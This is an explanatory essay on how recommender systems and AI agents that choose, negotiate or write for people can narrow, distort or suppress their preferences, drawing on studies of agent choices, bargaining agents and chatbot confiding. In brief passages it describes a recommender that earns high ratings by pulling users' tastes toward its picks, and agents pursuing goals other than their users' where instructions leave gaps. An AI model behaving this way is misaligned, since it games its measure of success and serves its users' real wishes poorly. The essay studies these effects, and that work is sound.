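Suppose Dana likes comedies and is indifferent to horror, so her taste is p = (1, 0). The system recommends a horror comedy, q = (0.6, 0.8), and η is 0.5. Her affinity for it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60. The film adds 0.5 × 0.60 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.18, 0.24) to her taste, which makes (1.18, 0.24). Dividing by the length of this vector, about 1.20, gives a new taste of (0.98, 0.20). Her affinity for the horror comedy is now 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.8, or about 0.75.

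The table shows what happens if the system keeps recommending horror comedies of the same kind.

| Films watched | Affinity for horror comedies | Affinity for purely frightening films | Match with her original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Dean and Morgenstern prove that high ratings are almost trivial to achieve in this model. The system needs only one item that the user likes slightly, and can recommend it until her taste matches. If the system tracked only Dana's ratings, it would appear to be getting better at finding films she likes, even though her taste had moved toward what it recommended. Users who started with varied tastes end up preferring a few items in the catalog, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

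One proposed alternative is to recommend things people enjoy while leaving their tastes roughly where they started. A system can do this by mixing recommendations at random so that their pulls cancel out. For Dana, it could choose at random between a slightly frightening comedy, (0.8, 0.6), and a gentle one, (0.8, −0.6). Her affinity for both is 0.8, and on average they don't shift her taste either way. The films have to stay close to her own taste, though. If they were (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), an early run of frightening ones would shift her taste slightly in that direction, and later films would tend to push it further. The guarantee that tastes stay roughly in place also requires people to become less impressionable over time, and the system gives up the higher ratings it could have had by changing Dana's taste.

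This is a model, not evidence that films change people this way. Its central assumption can also fail. Dean and Morgenstern cite research in which people quickly grew bored with very similar recommendations, which would make them like another horror comedy less, not more.

### A changed report or a changed taste?

If Dana's ratings of horror comedies rise over a month, she may have come to like them more, or the predictions displayed beside them may have pulled her ratings up. Her ratings of other films can help distinguish these explanations, because a displayed prediction should affect only the film it appears beside, while a change of taste should spread to other films. In the table, for example, Dana comes to like purely frightening films although the system never recommended one.

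To test whether recommendations change people's tastes or only the tastes they report, researchers could randomly assign people to receive a month of film recommendations, with or without displayed ratings, or to receive none. A week later, everyone would choose among new films without seeing ratings or recommendations. If people who had seen horror comedies chose more frightening films than the others did, their tastes would have changed. If the groups differed only in the ratings they gave while numbers were on the screen, only their reported tastes would have changed.

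None of the experiments described here did this. The song-pricing experiment comes closest, because people backed their answers with money after hearing the music, but they could still see the prediction, and people are often unsure what a song is worth to them. Adomavicius and colleagues also note that hardly anyone has tested whether the effect on ratings lasts for even a day. The organ donation experiment shows that a default changes which wishes get recorded, but nobody asked the participants privately what they wanted.

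More platform data alone wouldn't settle the question. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains that modelers either borrow rules such as biased assimilation from earlier research or learn from data how preferences change. A platform's data consist largely of clicks and ratings from people who were looking at its recommendations, so a model trained on them could wrongly count a rating swayed by a recommendation as a new taste.

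## What is lost when an AI agent chooses for someone?

A recommender can put a film at the top of the screen, but the viewer still decides what to watch. When people delegate the choice to an AI agent, the agent decides. If Dana tells her assistant to book dinner every Friday without asking her, she never sees the restaurants it passed over and has no chance to object. Several recent experiments compare what agents choose or negotiate for people with what people do for themselves. The experiments on films, books and Facebook pages concern people's tastes, while the bargaining experiments mostly measure how well an agent pursues a goal the experimenters set.

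### Unusual tastes and varied tastes

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things a person could lose by delegating. *Distinctiveness* is how unusual her choices are compared with other people's, and *diversity* is how much her own choices vary. Someone who listens only to Bulgarian choirs has distinctive tastes but little diversity. Someone who watches the most popular comedy, thriller and documentary has diverse tastes that are not very distinctive.

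Matz and colleagues scored distinctiveness by popularity. In their Facebook data, 12,353 people followed Eminem's page and 69 followed Édith Piaf's, so choosing Piaf counts as more distinctive. For diversity across topics, they used a measure called normalized entropy:

topical diversity = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k

Here k is the number of categories, such as music or sports, and each p is the share of a person's choices that falls in one category. The score is 1 if the choices are spread evenly across the categories and 0 if they all fall in one. With four categories, a split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent scores 0.68. They also measured *psychological diversity*, which is high when the pages a person chooses attract followers with very different personalities.

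### What the agents picked

The Facebook study used profiles that 1,000 Americans had shared with a research app between 2007 and 2012. Matz and colleagues took 110 pages that each person followed, used ten to describe the person, and arranged the other 100 in 50 pairs. GPT-4o then picked one page from each pair. A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalized agent was given the user's age and gender, the ten pages, and a 20-line profile based on the user's status updates. For a human baseline, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

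In a later experiment, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from catalogs of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, then chose the same number of items for each person. The personalized agent worked from a 20-line summary of the person's past messages to ChatGPT. The researchers had no personality data on these items' audiences, so they measured psychological diversity by how much the items' descriptions differed.

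The table shows how far the agents' choices were from the human baseline, in standard deviations (d).

| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook pages: psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Catalogs: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Catalogs: topical diversity | +0.29 | No clear difference |
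| Catalogs: psychological diversity | +0.29 | −0.18 |

In both studies, the generic agent favored popular options, and personalization reduced or reversed this tendency. But on both measures of diversity, the personalized agent's choices for each person were less diverse than the generic agent's.

The effects in the Facebook study are small, partly because of its design. Users already followed both pages in every pair, so the agents could shift their choices only slightly toward the mainstream. The study also compared the agents' choices with a random sample of users' tastes, rather than with choices the users had made. Given Beyoncé and a page called Grilling Out, a user might have picked Beyoncé too. The study therefore can't show that the agents chose more conventionally than the users would have.

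In the catalog experiment, which has a real human baseline, the personalized agent chose less popular items than people chose for themselves. This isn't necessarily good for them. A person whose ChatGPT history is mostly about tax law may get a tax law podcast she doesn't want to hear. Popularity is also an imperfect measure of how different people are from one another. If agents gave everyone the same obscure documentary, each person's choice would count as distinctive even though all the choices were identical. Neither measure shows whether people would have enjoyed what the agent picked.

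### The favorite, every time

In Salon's *AI is turning you basic*, the researchers describe two informal tests that help to explain the pattern. First, they asked ChatGPT 100 times to recommend a flavor from the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins, posing as a different customer each time. It recommended Pralines 'N Cream or Mint Chocolate Chip, the two most popular flavors, 96 times. Then they set up an assistant for a customer who had chosen Nutty Coconut 70 percent of the time and divided her other choices evenly among three flavors. The assistant picked Nutty Coconut all 100 times.

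Someone trying to guess this customer's order would do the same. Guessing Nutty Coconut every time is right on 70 percent of visits. Copying her habits, by guessing Nutty Coconut 70 percent of the time and each of the other three flavors 10 percent of the time, is right on only 52 percent (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). So an agent that aims to be right as often as possible will choose Nutty Coconut every time, even if it knows her habits perfectly.

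A personalized agent chooses the customer's own favorite instead of the population's. People have different favorites, so their choices still differ from one another's, which protects distinctiveness. But each person gets only her favorite, so if each flavor counts as a category, this customer's diversity score falls from 0.68 to 0.

Whether she loses anything depends on why she used to vary her order. If she was in the mood for something else on 30 visits out of 100, the agent orders the wrong flavor on those visits. If she enjoys variety for its own sake, she may enjoy Nutty Coconut less when she has it every time. But if she liked all four flavors about equally and chose almost at random, she loses little. Her past orders look the same in each case, so an agent that sees only those orders can't tell why she varied them.

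### One choice at a time

Matz and colleagues also found that agents narrowed people's choices much more when the agents picked items one at a time than when they picked them all at once. In one version, the agent was personalized with the items a participant had already picked from a catalog and had to choose others from it. The topical diversity of people's own choices was 0.36 standard deviations lower than that of a random selection. The agent's choices were 0.39 standard deviations below the random selection when it picked the whole list at once and 1.72 below it when it picked one item at a time.

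In the one-by-one version, each item the agent picked was added to the list of the person's choices before it made the next pick. The agent was therefore treating its own choices as evidence of the person's taste, much as a recommender does when it learns from ratings that its own predictions have influenced. This can't be the whole explanation, because the generic agent kept no such list and its picks also became less varied when it chose one by one. It couldn't see its earlier picks, so it may have been unable to balance them. Dana's assistant books one dinner a week, which is closer to picking one by one than to planning a year of dinners at once.

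Most personalized agents also failed to preserve differences in how adventurous people were. Participants who made unusual or varied choices were generally no more likely than others to get such choices from their agents. Agents that had seen a person's earlier picks from the same catalog preserved these differences better, especially when they made all their choices at once. But they tended to choose more narrowly than agents that relied on ChatGPT histories.

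Participants had browsed the catalogs in a random order, one meant to appeal to a general audience, or one that a model had tailored to them. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were, although it may have changed which items they picked. In this experiment, the variety of choices changed when an AI made them for people, but hardly changed when it only sorted the options.

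### Haggling over a Toyota

The results of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) seem to suggest the opposite. Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so they had $4,000 to divide if they agreed on a price and gained nothing if they didn't. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Other people negotiated the same sale directly with each other.

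The prices the AI agents reached were, if anything, more dispersed than those the people reached, which suggests that the agents did not make everyone behave alike. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes also titled *Agentic Interactions*, reports from a talk by Imas that differences between the people who wrote the instructions accounted for 73 percent of this variation. Measured characteristics, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17 percent, and the text of the instructions explained 63 percent. These figures overlap because a person's characteristics affect what she writes.

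The agents had no information about the people who wrote their instructions beyond what the instructions revealed. Even so, the writer's gender predicted how well an agent did, and the gender gap was the reverse of the one between human negotiators. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), a separate study, interprets the experiment as showing that prompts are "carriers of human heterogeneity".

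### Why tastes narrowed and prices spread out

One difference is who wrote the instructions. The people in the Facebook study had never asked for an agent, and the researchers wrote the instructions from one template, filling in a few details about each user. In the car experiment, people wrote their own, so the prompt included their ideas about how to bargain.

Participants in Imas and colleagues' study also wrote much more about the task. The researchers asked them for a "strategic playbook" that would work in many situations, and showed them good and bad examples. The Facebook agent had ten page names and a general profile, which give little help in choosing between Beyoncé and Grilling Out. Both results are consistent with Castro and colleagues' model of communication, in which an AI relies less on its prior when it gets a more informative message.

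The studies also measured different things. In the car experiment, everyone had the same goal of getting as much of the $4,000 as possible. Prices varied widely partly because some people had less of what Imas and colleagues call *machine fluency*, the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goal. Those people got much less of what they wanted than others did. In the Facebook study, people wanted different things, so more varied choices would have been a sign that the agent was serving them well.

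The contrast looks even larger because the human baseline was unusually uniform in the car experiment and unusually varied in the Facebook one. When two people bargained over the car, the most common result was an even split, which kept prices close together. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a second-hand account from a company that sells simulated buyers, reports that about 35 percent of deals between people were even splits, compared with about 14 percent of deals between agents, and that the variance of outcomes was 16.5 percent higher with agents. The Facebook baseline was a random draw from each person's own tastes, with no such norm to make people's choices more alike.

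An experiment could test how much the instructions matter by asking people to choose a dozen films in private and then instruct an agent to choose another dozen. Some would write a single line, and others would write a page and test it first. If agents narrow people's tastes mainly because their instructions lack detail, the longer instructions should produce choices about as unusual and varied as people's own. If the agent still picked only what each person likes most, the cause would be how it turns a description into a choice.

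Instructions can never cover every situation. *Agentic Interactions* warns of a *specification hazard*, the risk that an agent will pursue something other than its user's goal where the instructions leave gaps. Bronevetsky notes that agents trained specifically to negotiate may depend less on how people word their instructions, which would reduce the dispersion. He adds that dispersion could be much larger among people whose goals really differ, as they do in matters of taste.

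### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents traded the real belongings of Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met afterward to exchange the goods. Participants rated the deals close to 4 on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, and 46 percent of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

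The agents had little information about their owners, yet one bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had "such an accurate model of someone's preferences". A single case might be luck, and the agent missed the crucial fact that he already owned the board. Buying a snowboard may not change someone's taste in snowboards, but he usually stops wanting to buy another. People who shop for themselves never have to state such facts, so they may not think to mention them in an interview.

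Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same instructions, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and people with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes similar research in which weaker seller agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit.

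Participants seemed not to notice the difference. They rated deals by Opus and Haiku as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06), and were only slightly more satisfied with those by Opus, which was not a statistically significant difference. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, and 17 preferred Opus's results while 11 preferred Haiku's.

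This evidence is weaker than it seems, because at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the Opus results for the difference to be significant. The survey could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the results apart. People may also have cared more about which objects they got than about a few dollars. Still, someone who delegates in practice sees only one result, so they have even less chance of noticing that another agent would have done better.

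How people told their agents to behave made little difference to the deals. Those who asked for aggressive bargaining were not significantly more likely to sell their items and did not pay less for what they bought. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview. The deals therefore reflected the prices people gave, but the style they asked for mostly affected how the agents talked. For example, one agent haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its owner had requested it.

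Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this result and *Agentic Interactions*. But a brief request to bargain hard gives an agent much less information than a tested playbook, and 69 people are too few to rule out a small effect. The results also seem to conflict on whether a better AI model helps, since Imas and colleagues found that it made little difference. That could be because the better model improved the agents on both sides, so neither gained an advantage, whereas in Anthropic's mixed markets some people had a stronger negotiator than the person they were dealing with.

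The volunteers were Anthropic employees willing to let the company's product trade their belongings, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how the general public would react. *Project Deal* also compares agents with each other, not with people trading for themselves, so it can't show which purchases the volunteers would have made or refused in person.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared delegating a negotiation to an AI with two kinds of AI help that leave the person in charge. The study's 243 participants each played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading colored chips. The experimenters privately told each player what every color was worth to them. Players valued the colors differently, so a trade could benefit both sides.

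Each game offered one kind of help, which players could use or ignore on every turn. All three kinds used the same Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser proposed a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. The table shows which kind of help people said they would want in a future game, how often they used each kind to make offers, and the group's gains as a share of the most it could have earned.

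| Kind of help | Would choose it again | Used it for offers | Group's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | About 54% |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | About 56% |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | About 62% |
| None | 21% | Not applicable | About 54% |

People preferred the adviser, but groups earned the most when they had access to the delegate. One player who liked the adviser explained, "I still have full control." Players who wanted no AI were the least confident in their own play, so believing they were better than the machine was probably not their reason for rejecting help.

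The delegate's advantage is uncertain. The gain over groups without AI was significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so the comparison was not randomized. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. That left people less time to read the adviser's proposal or act on the coach's comments, while those using the delegate had nothing more to do.

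Zhu and colleagues attribute the results to what they call a *human filter*. When players asked the adviser for an offer, they changed it 29 percent of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 31 percent of coached players revised their offers after reading the feedback. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their initial decision 96 percent of the time.

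But the filter doesn't explain the difference between the adviser and the delegate very well. Accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, close to the delegate's 3.29, and there were about as many of them. Most of the difference came from offers that people made without AI, which averaged 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's trades improved the offers available to everyone, but they acknowledge that good bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves when the alternative was to hand over the move completely.

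Even if human edits did lower the gains, they may have expressed a preference. People in this game tended to favor cautious, even exchanges, such as one chip for one chip. The experimenters scored trades only by the values they had assigned to the chips, so this tendency counted as a mistake. Some players may have wanted a fair trade more than a few extra cents, but the delegate wasn't instructed to consider that. A dinner choice has no assigned values to score it against. If Dana's assistant proposes the Italian restaurant and she changes it to the Thai one, her edit is the only evidence it gets of what she wanted that night.

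## When do people resist a machine, perform for it, or confide in it?

About a fifth of the players in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining games wanted no AI help in a future game. Instead of deferring or staying silent, other people may choose against a machine's prediction, click strategically to steer a recommender, or tell a chatbot things they would rather not tell a stranger. Studies of these reactions measured tastes in music and consumer products, applicants' descriptions of themselves, and preferences about whom to talk to.

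### Choosing against a prediction

*Reactance* is the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. Jack Brehm, who ran the 1956 experiment on household products, set out the theory in 1966. If an assistant removed every Thai restaurant from Dana's list, reactance might make her more determined to eat Thai food. A prediction removes no options, but it can still make a person feel that she isn't really choosing.

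In *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, André, Carmon and colleagues (2017) describe experiments that three of them ran with Rom Schrift. When people heard that a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences, they chose options they liked less. When they heard instead that the program could determine how consistent their choices were with those preferences, they stuck with their favorites. People who ranked the options instead of choosing one also kept to their real preferences, even after hearing that they were predictable.

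A program also analyzed people's preferences in the consistency condition, so analysis alone doesn't put them off. The honest rankings suggest that the prediction didn't change their tastes. Their choices therefore didn't reflect what they liked, although they may have expressed a wish to show that they were free to choose. A retailer that learned from these purchases would misjudge which products people liked.

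André and colleagues give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The law professors Bartholomew and Becher mention a study in which people booking travel learned that their choices could be predicted, then deliberately picked trips that didn't match their stated preferences. This may be the same research that André and colleagues describe, in which case the two accounts are one piece of evidence.

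The result seems to conflict with Adomavicius and colleagues' finding that people's ratings shift toward the predictions they are shown, but the two situations differ. People can take a predicted rating of 4.5 stars as information about a restaurant, while "we know what you will choose" is a claim about the diner. People also mostly responded to the stars by giving a rating, which is closer to ranking than to choosing.

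### How many people want to choose?

If people generally value choosing for its own sake, they should avoid options that someone has selected for them. Grüner and Rohde (2022) tested this in *The Value of Choice* by offering members of a German survey panel three lotteries with real money at stake. One group picked directly from all three. The other first decided whether to take a preselected lottery or choose between the remaining two.

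More people took a lottery when it was preselected. On average, they would have paid a little to avoid making the extra choice. Grüner and Rohde estimate that about 41 percent of people valued the extra choice, but those who valued it most put its value at only about 8 percent of the preselected lottery's payoffs. Those who most wanted to avoid it valued avoiding it at 11 percent of those payoffs.

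These choices reflect people's taste for risk, and no AI was involved, so the experiment doesn't test how people react to a machine that predicts them. It does suggest that many people accept a preselected option because they would rather not choose. Some earlier experiments found the opposite. A brand lost support when researchers presented it alone instead of in a group. But those choices were hypothetical, and Grüner and Rohde point out that when nothing is at stake, people might pick the larger set just for entertainment.

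The same caution applies to surveys about AI agents. Bartholomew and Becher cite one by the consultancy Bain, in which most consumers said they would not want an agent to complete a purchase on its own. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and they may feel differently when they have a tedious purchase to make.

### Clicking for the next recommendation

A person who knows that a recommender learns from her clicks has a reason to consider how they will affect later recommendations, as well as what she enjoys at the moment. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call this *strategization* in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, and they call a user who considers only her immediate enjoyment naive.

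One of their examples is a user who skips a cat video for fear of getting nothing else. Suppose watching it would give Dana 3 units of pleasure. She believes that if she watches, the next ten videos will all be about cats and worth 1 unit each, and that if she skips it, they will be a mixture worth 2 units each. Watching gives her 13 units in total and skipping gives her 20, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. If she thought the system learned only from likes, she could watch without pressing "like" and get 23. If only one more video were coming, she would watch, since that gives her 4 units and skipping gives her 2.

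*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) analyzes a platform that sorts users into a few types, such as people who click only on horror and people who click on anything. A user who clicks on everything she likes can be classified as someone who clicks on anything. If she ignores some of what she likes, the platform classifies her as a horror fan and shows her a feed that suits her better. In Castro and colleagues' model, a more accurate message always brings the AI's output closer to what the user wants, but when a recommender's categories are crude, a less accurate message can get her a better feed.

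To test whether people do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random, so everyone faced the same system whatever they believed about it. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and gave the rest no such information.

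Participants who heard about likes used the "like" and "dislike" buttons 1.9 times as much as those who heard about listening time. People who expected personal recommendations behaved differently from those who did not on almost every measure, and *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* (Cen) reports that the first group used likes and dislikes more often.

Telling people that likes matter is close to asking them to press the like button, so the first result could be simple compliance. Cen and colleagues reply that people also changed behavior the instructions hadn't mentioned. Promising people personal recommendations is a better test, because it gave them a reason to influence the algorithm without telling them which button to press.

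Neither result shows that people misstated their tastes. Someone who likes a song and presses "like" because she expects it to count has expressed her preference more clearly than someone who doesn't bother. The researchers did not know which songs people enjoyed, so they could not tell false signals from additional honest ones.

The evidence that people misstate their preferences comes from a survey after the experiment. Nearly half of participants said they strategize on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. Participants were answering whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and the question included examples of both, which probably encouraged some of them to say yes.

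### Sounding analytical for an AI

Music listeners generally want a recommender to learn their tastes, even if they have to mislead it about a particular song, whereas job applicants want a favorable assessment, whether or not it is accurate. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) examined how applicants present themselves when an AI judges them, in 12 studies with 13,342 people. The studies measured how people describe their way of thinking, not their tastes or opinions.

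In one study, 1,138 people answered questions twice, at least four days apart, about how they approach tasks. Those who first answered with no mention of assessment averaged 5.42 on a 7-point scale of analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. When people answered first with no assessor and later for an AI, their average rose from 5.39 to 5.87.

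Everyone in this study answered all the questions, but if the answers given with no assessor are roughly accurate, people exaggerated how analytical they were when they expected an AI to judge them. This misstatement hides applicants' more intuitive way of working from the assessor. Of the 0.43-point gap between the AI and no-assessment groups, 0.18 points also appeared with a human assessor, so replacing a human recruiter with an AI accounts for the other 0.25.

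These answers may have been sincere, since the questions were about how people *would* approach a task, and someone might plan to be more logical if an AI were going to judge her work. Other experiments make this explanation less likely. Participants who wanted to join a real research pool had to rank eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how accurately each described them. An accurate ranking should not depend on whether they expected a human or an AI to assess them.

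The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to between 10, if they take the top four places, and 26, if they take the bottom four. A lower total means that people presented themselves as more analytical. The table shows the median totals in four experiments, three of which included an extra condition.

| Human assessor | AI assessor | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16 | None |
| 20 | 18 | AI, after participants wrote why their expectations of it might be wrong: 20 |
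| 20 | 19 | AI, after participants wrote why it might focus on emotion and intuition: 21 |
| 20 | 18 | AI first, with a human making the final decision: 19 |

The differences are small, but they appear in every experiment. The extra conditions suggest that people were responding to what they thought the AI would reward. After considering that an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition, they presented themselves as more intuitive than people did for a human. Correcting a mistaken belief about an AI may therefore lead people to change their performance rather than stop performing. If the original belief is wrong, applicants gain nothing by misrepresenting themselves.

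Deutsch and Gerard doubted that a computing machine could exert much normative influence. The robots in the conformity experiments had nothing to give the participants. An AI that screens applicants controls something they want, so they may try to please it even if they don't care whether it likes them.

Goergen and colleagues also estimated that if an employer required a score above 6, 27 percent of participants would qualify only when an AI assessed them. Chance probably explains some of these cases, since people answer the same questions slightly differently from one week to the next. Evidence from real hiring is weaker. On the freelancing platform Upwork, 278 applicants described themselves as slightly more analytical for an AI than for a human (4.41 against 4.02 out of 7), but the researchers couldn't guarantee that the two groups were comparable.

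### Telling a chatbot instead of a stranger

Aharoni and Fridlund found that people did less to appease an interviewer they believed was a computer, which suggests that people might also tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a person. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. In three studies, 76, 70 and 63 percent chose the AI.

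Overall, people expected more emotional support from a human, but also more judgment. Those who chose the AI expected a human to be much more judgmental, while those who chose a human expected no difference. Expected support and expected judgment both predicted people's choices, and support predicted them more strongly. These are correlations, and some people may have adjusted their beliefs to fit the partner they already wanted. The studies measured whom people chose and how willing they were to share, not how much they revealed.

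In the second and third studies, participants had a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human listener, assigned mostly at random, so many didn't get the partner they had asked for. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive. Among the 944 people whose conversations Shi and colleagues analyzed, the AI got clearly better ratings than the human listeners only from people who had asked for it. Yet an automated check rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for the AI.

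After talking to a human, people also rated human listeners as 1.23 points less judgmental than before, a drop almost as large as the 1.32-point gap they had expected between humans and AI. So people preferred the machine at least partly because they overestimated how judgmental a stranger would be. But the strangers in the study had been told to be supportive, so this result may not hold outside the laboratory.

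Before the conversation, about 68 percent of those who would talk to the AI and 62 percent of those who would talk to a human wanted an AI. Afterwards, 70 percent of the first group and 46 percent of the second said they would choose an AI next time. Talking to the AI raised the share by about 2 points, and talking to a human lowered it by about 17. Shi and colleagues conclude that people tend to want whichever partner they have just had, but most of the difference between the groups came from people who found a human stranger better company than they had feared.

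Shi and colleagues note that some answers may have been strategic. Someone who asked for a human and got an AI might ask for an AI next time, hoping to get a human. If so, some people were performing even when they answered this question about confiding.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

In their fourth study, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI to follow people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to talk to about personal issues. In this study, "a human" could mean a friend or therapist, which may be why far fewer people initially chose the AI than in the earlier studies.

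| Topic of conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who talked with a chatbot daily about impersonal matters barely changed whom they wanted to confide in, so the topic of conversation apparently mattered, not just daily use. People whose conversations included more of their own problems, or more replies that validated their feelings, were also more likely to choose an AI at the end. Causation could run either way, because people who are growing fond of a chatbot will tell it more.

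Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. At the start, 31.6 percent of the personal group were already willing to choose an AI, compared with 20.2 percent of the impersonal group. If the groups were about the same size, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large. People who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have dropped out when the study required it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but the people who stayed may still have been easier to persuade.

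The result looks like a shift in people's preferences rather than suppression, but the study recorded only what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to in their own lives.

Confiding a preference to a chatbot may not affect the decision, because the chatbot may have no part in it. If Dana tells a chatbot that she is tired of her partner choosing every restaurant, she has said something she may have told nobody else, but her partner will still choose the next one. The conversation helps if it prepares her to raise the subject with him. If it relieves her frustration enough that she never does, her wish has less effect than it might have had without the chatbot.

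### What opens expression and what closes it

Higher stakes give people more reason to manage what a machine learns about them, but don't necessarily make them less honest. Cen and colleagues distinguish people who want a correct decision from people who want a positive one, such as a loan approval. Listeners who expected personal recommendations gave the music player more signals, and most had good reason to make those signals informative. Applicants gave a flattering account of themselves because an accurate one might have lost them the place.

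Whether the AI decides also matters. Applicants exaggerated less when a human made the final decision than when an AI decided alone. The chatbots in Shi and colleagues' studies made no decisions, and people willingly told them about emotional experiences. But those studies asked about feelings, while the hiring studies asked about thinking styles, so the difference in openness could come from the subject. A better test would ask everyone the same questions about how they like to work, but tell some that the AI is choosing whom to hire and others that it is only giving them private advice.

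None of these experiments varied who would see the answers. People who chose the AI expected it to be more confidential, but this belief predicted their choice less well than how much judgment or support they expected. They might be less open if they knew an employer could read the conversation.

Suppose Dana would like to work four days a week. She might tell a chatbot at home but leave it out of an application that an AI will screen. She would probably also hide it from a human recruiter, in which case the AI isn't the reason she keeps quiet. If she learned that her employer's software had predicted she would ask for shorter hours, the experiments on predictability suggest that she might ask to stay full-time just to prove it wrong. That seems less likely when a weekly day off is at stake than when she is picking a product in an experiment.

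## When is this a harm, and how common is it in everyday use?

Dana loses very little if she eats Italian food on a Friday when she wanted Thai. In Castro and colleagues' model, well-informed people who accept an AI's default without explaining themselves are better off than they would be without the AI. Suppressing a preference does more harm when it matters a great deal to the person or when other people need to hear it.

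### The case for harm

Suppose Dana argues with her sister and asks an AI to write her sister a message. Dana wants to apologize, but the draft defends her behavior, and she sends it unchanged because she is tired. The message goes out under her name without expressing her view. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Part of what they lost was authorship, since a person can care about choosing her own words even if someone else's would have worked just as well.

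People who hand over choices may also get less practice at working out what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the philosopher John Dewey's view that people work out their goals while acting and adjust them based on the results. Dana presumably learned that she likes Thai food by ordering it. If an assistant had chosen all her dinners since she was 18, she might have had fewer bad meals, but also fewer chances to discover what she likes. The experiments on AI agents didn't follow people for long enough to test this, so it remains a conjecture.

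Other people also rely on hearing what someone wants. Suppose 400 diners in a town want Thai food on Fridays, but 150 of them accept the Italian tables that their assistants suggest. The owner of the Thai restaurant sees 250 customers. If she needs 300 to break even, she closes, and the 250 who did ask for Thai food lose their restaurant too. Each of the 150 may have decided sensibly, since one Italian dinner was only a small disappointment. A town council that reads AI-drafted letters from residents could similarly misjudge what the residents want.

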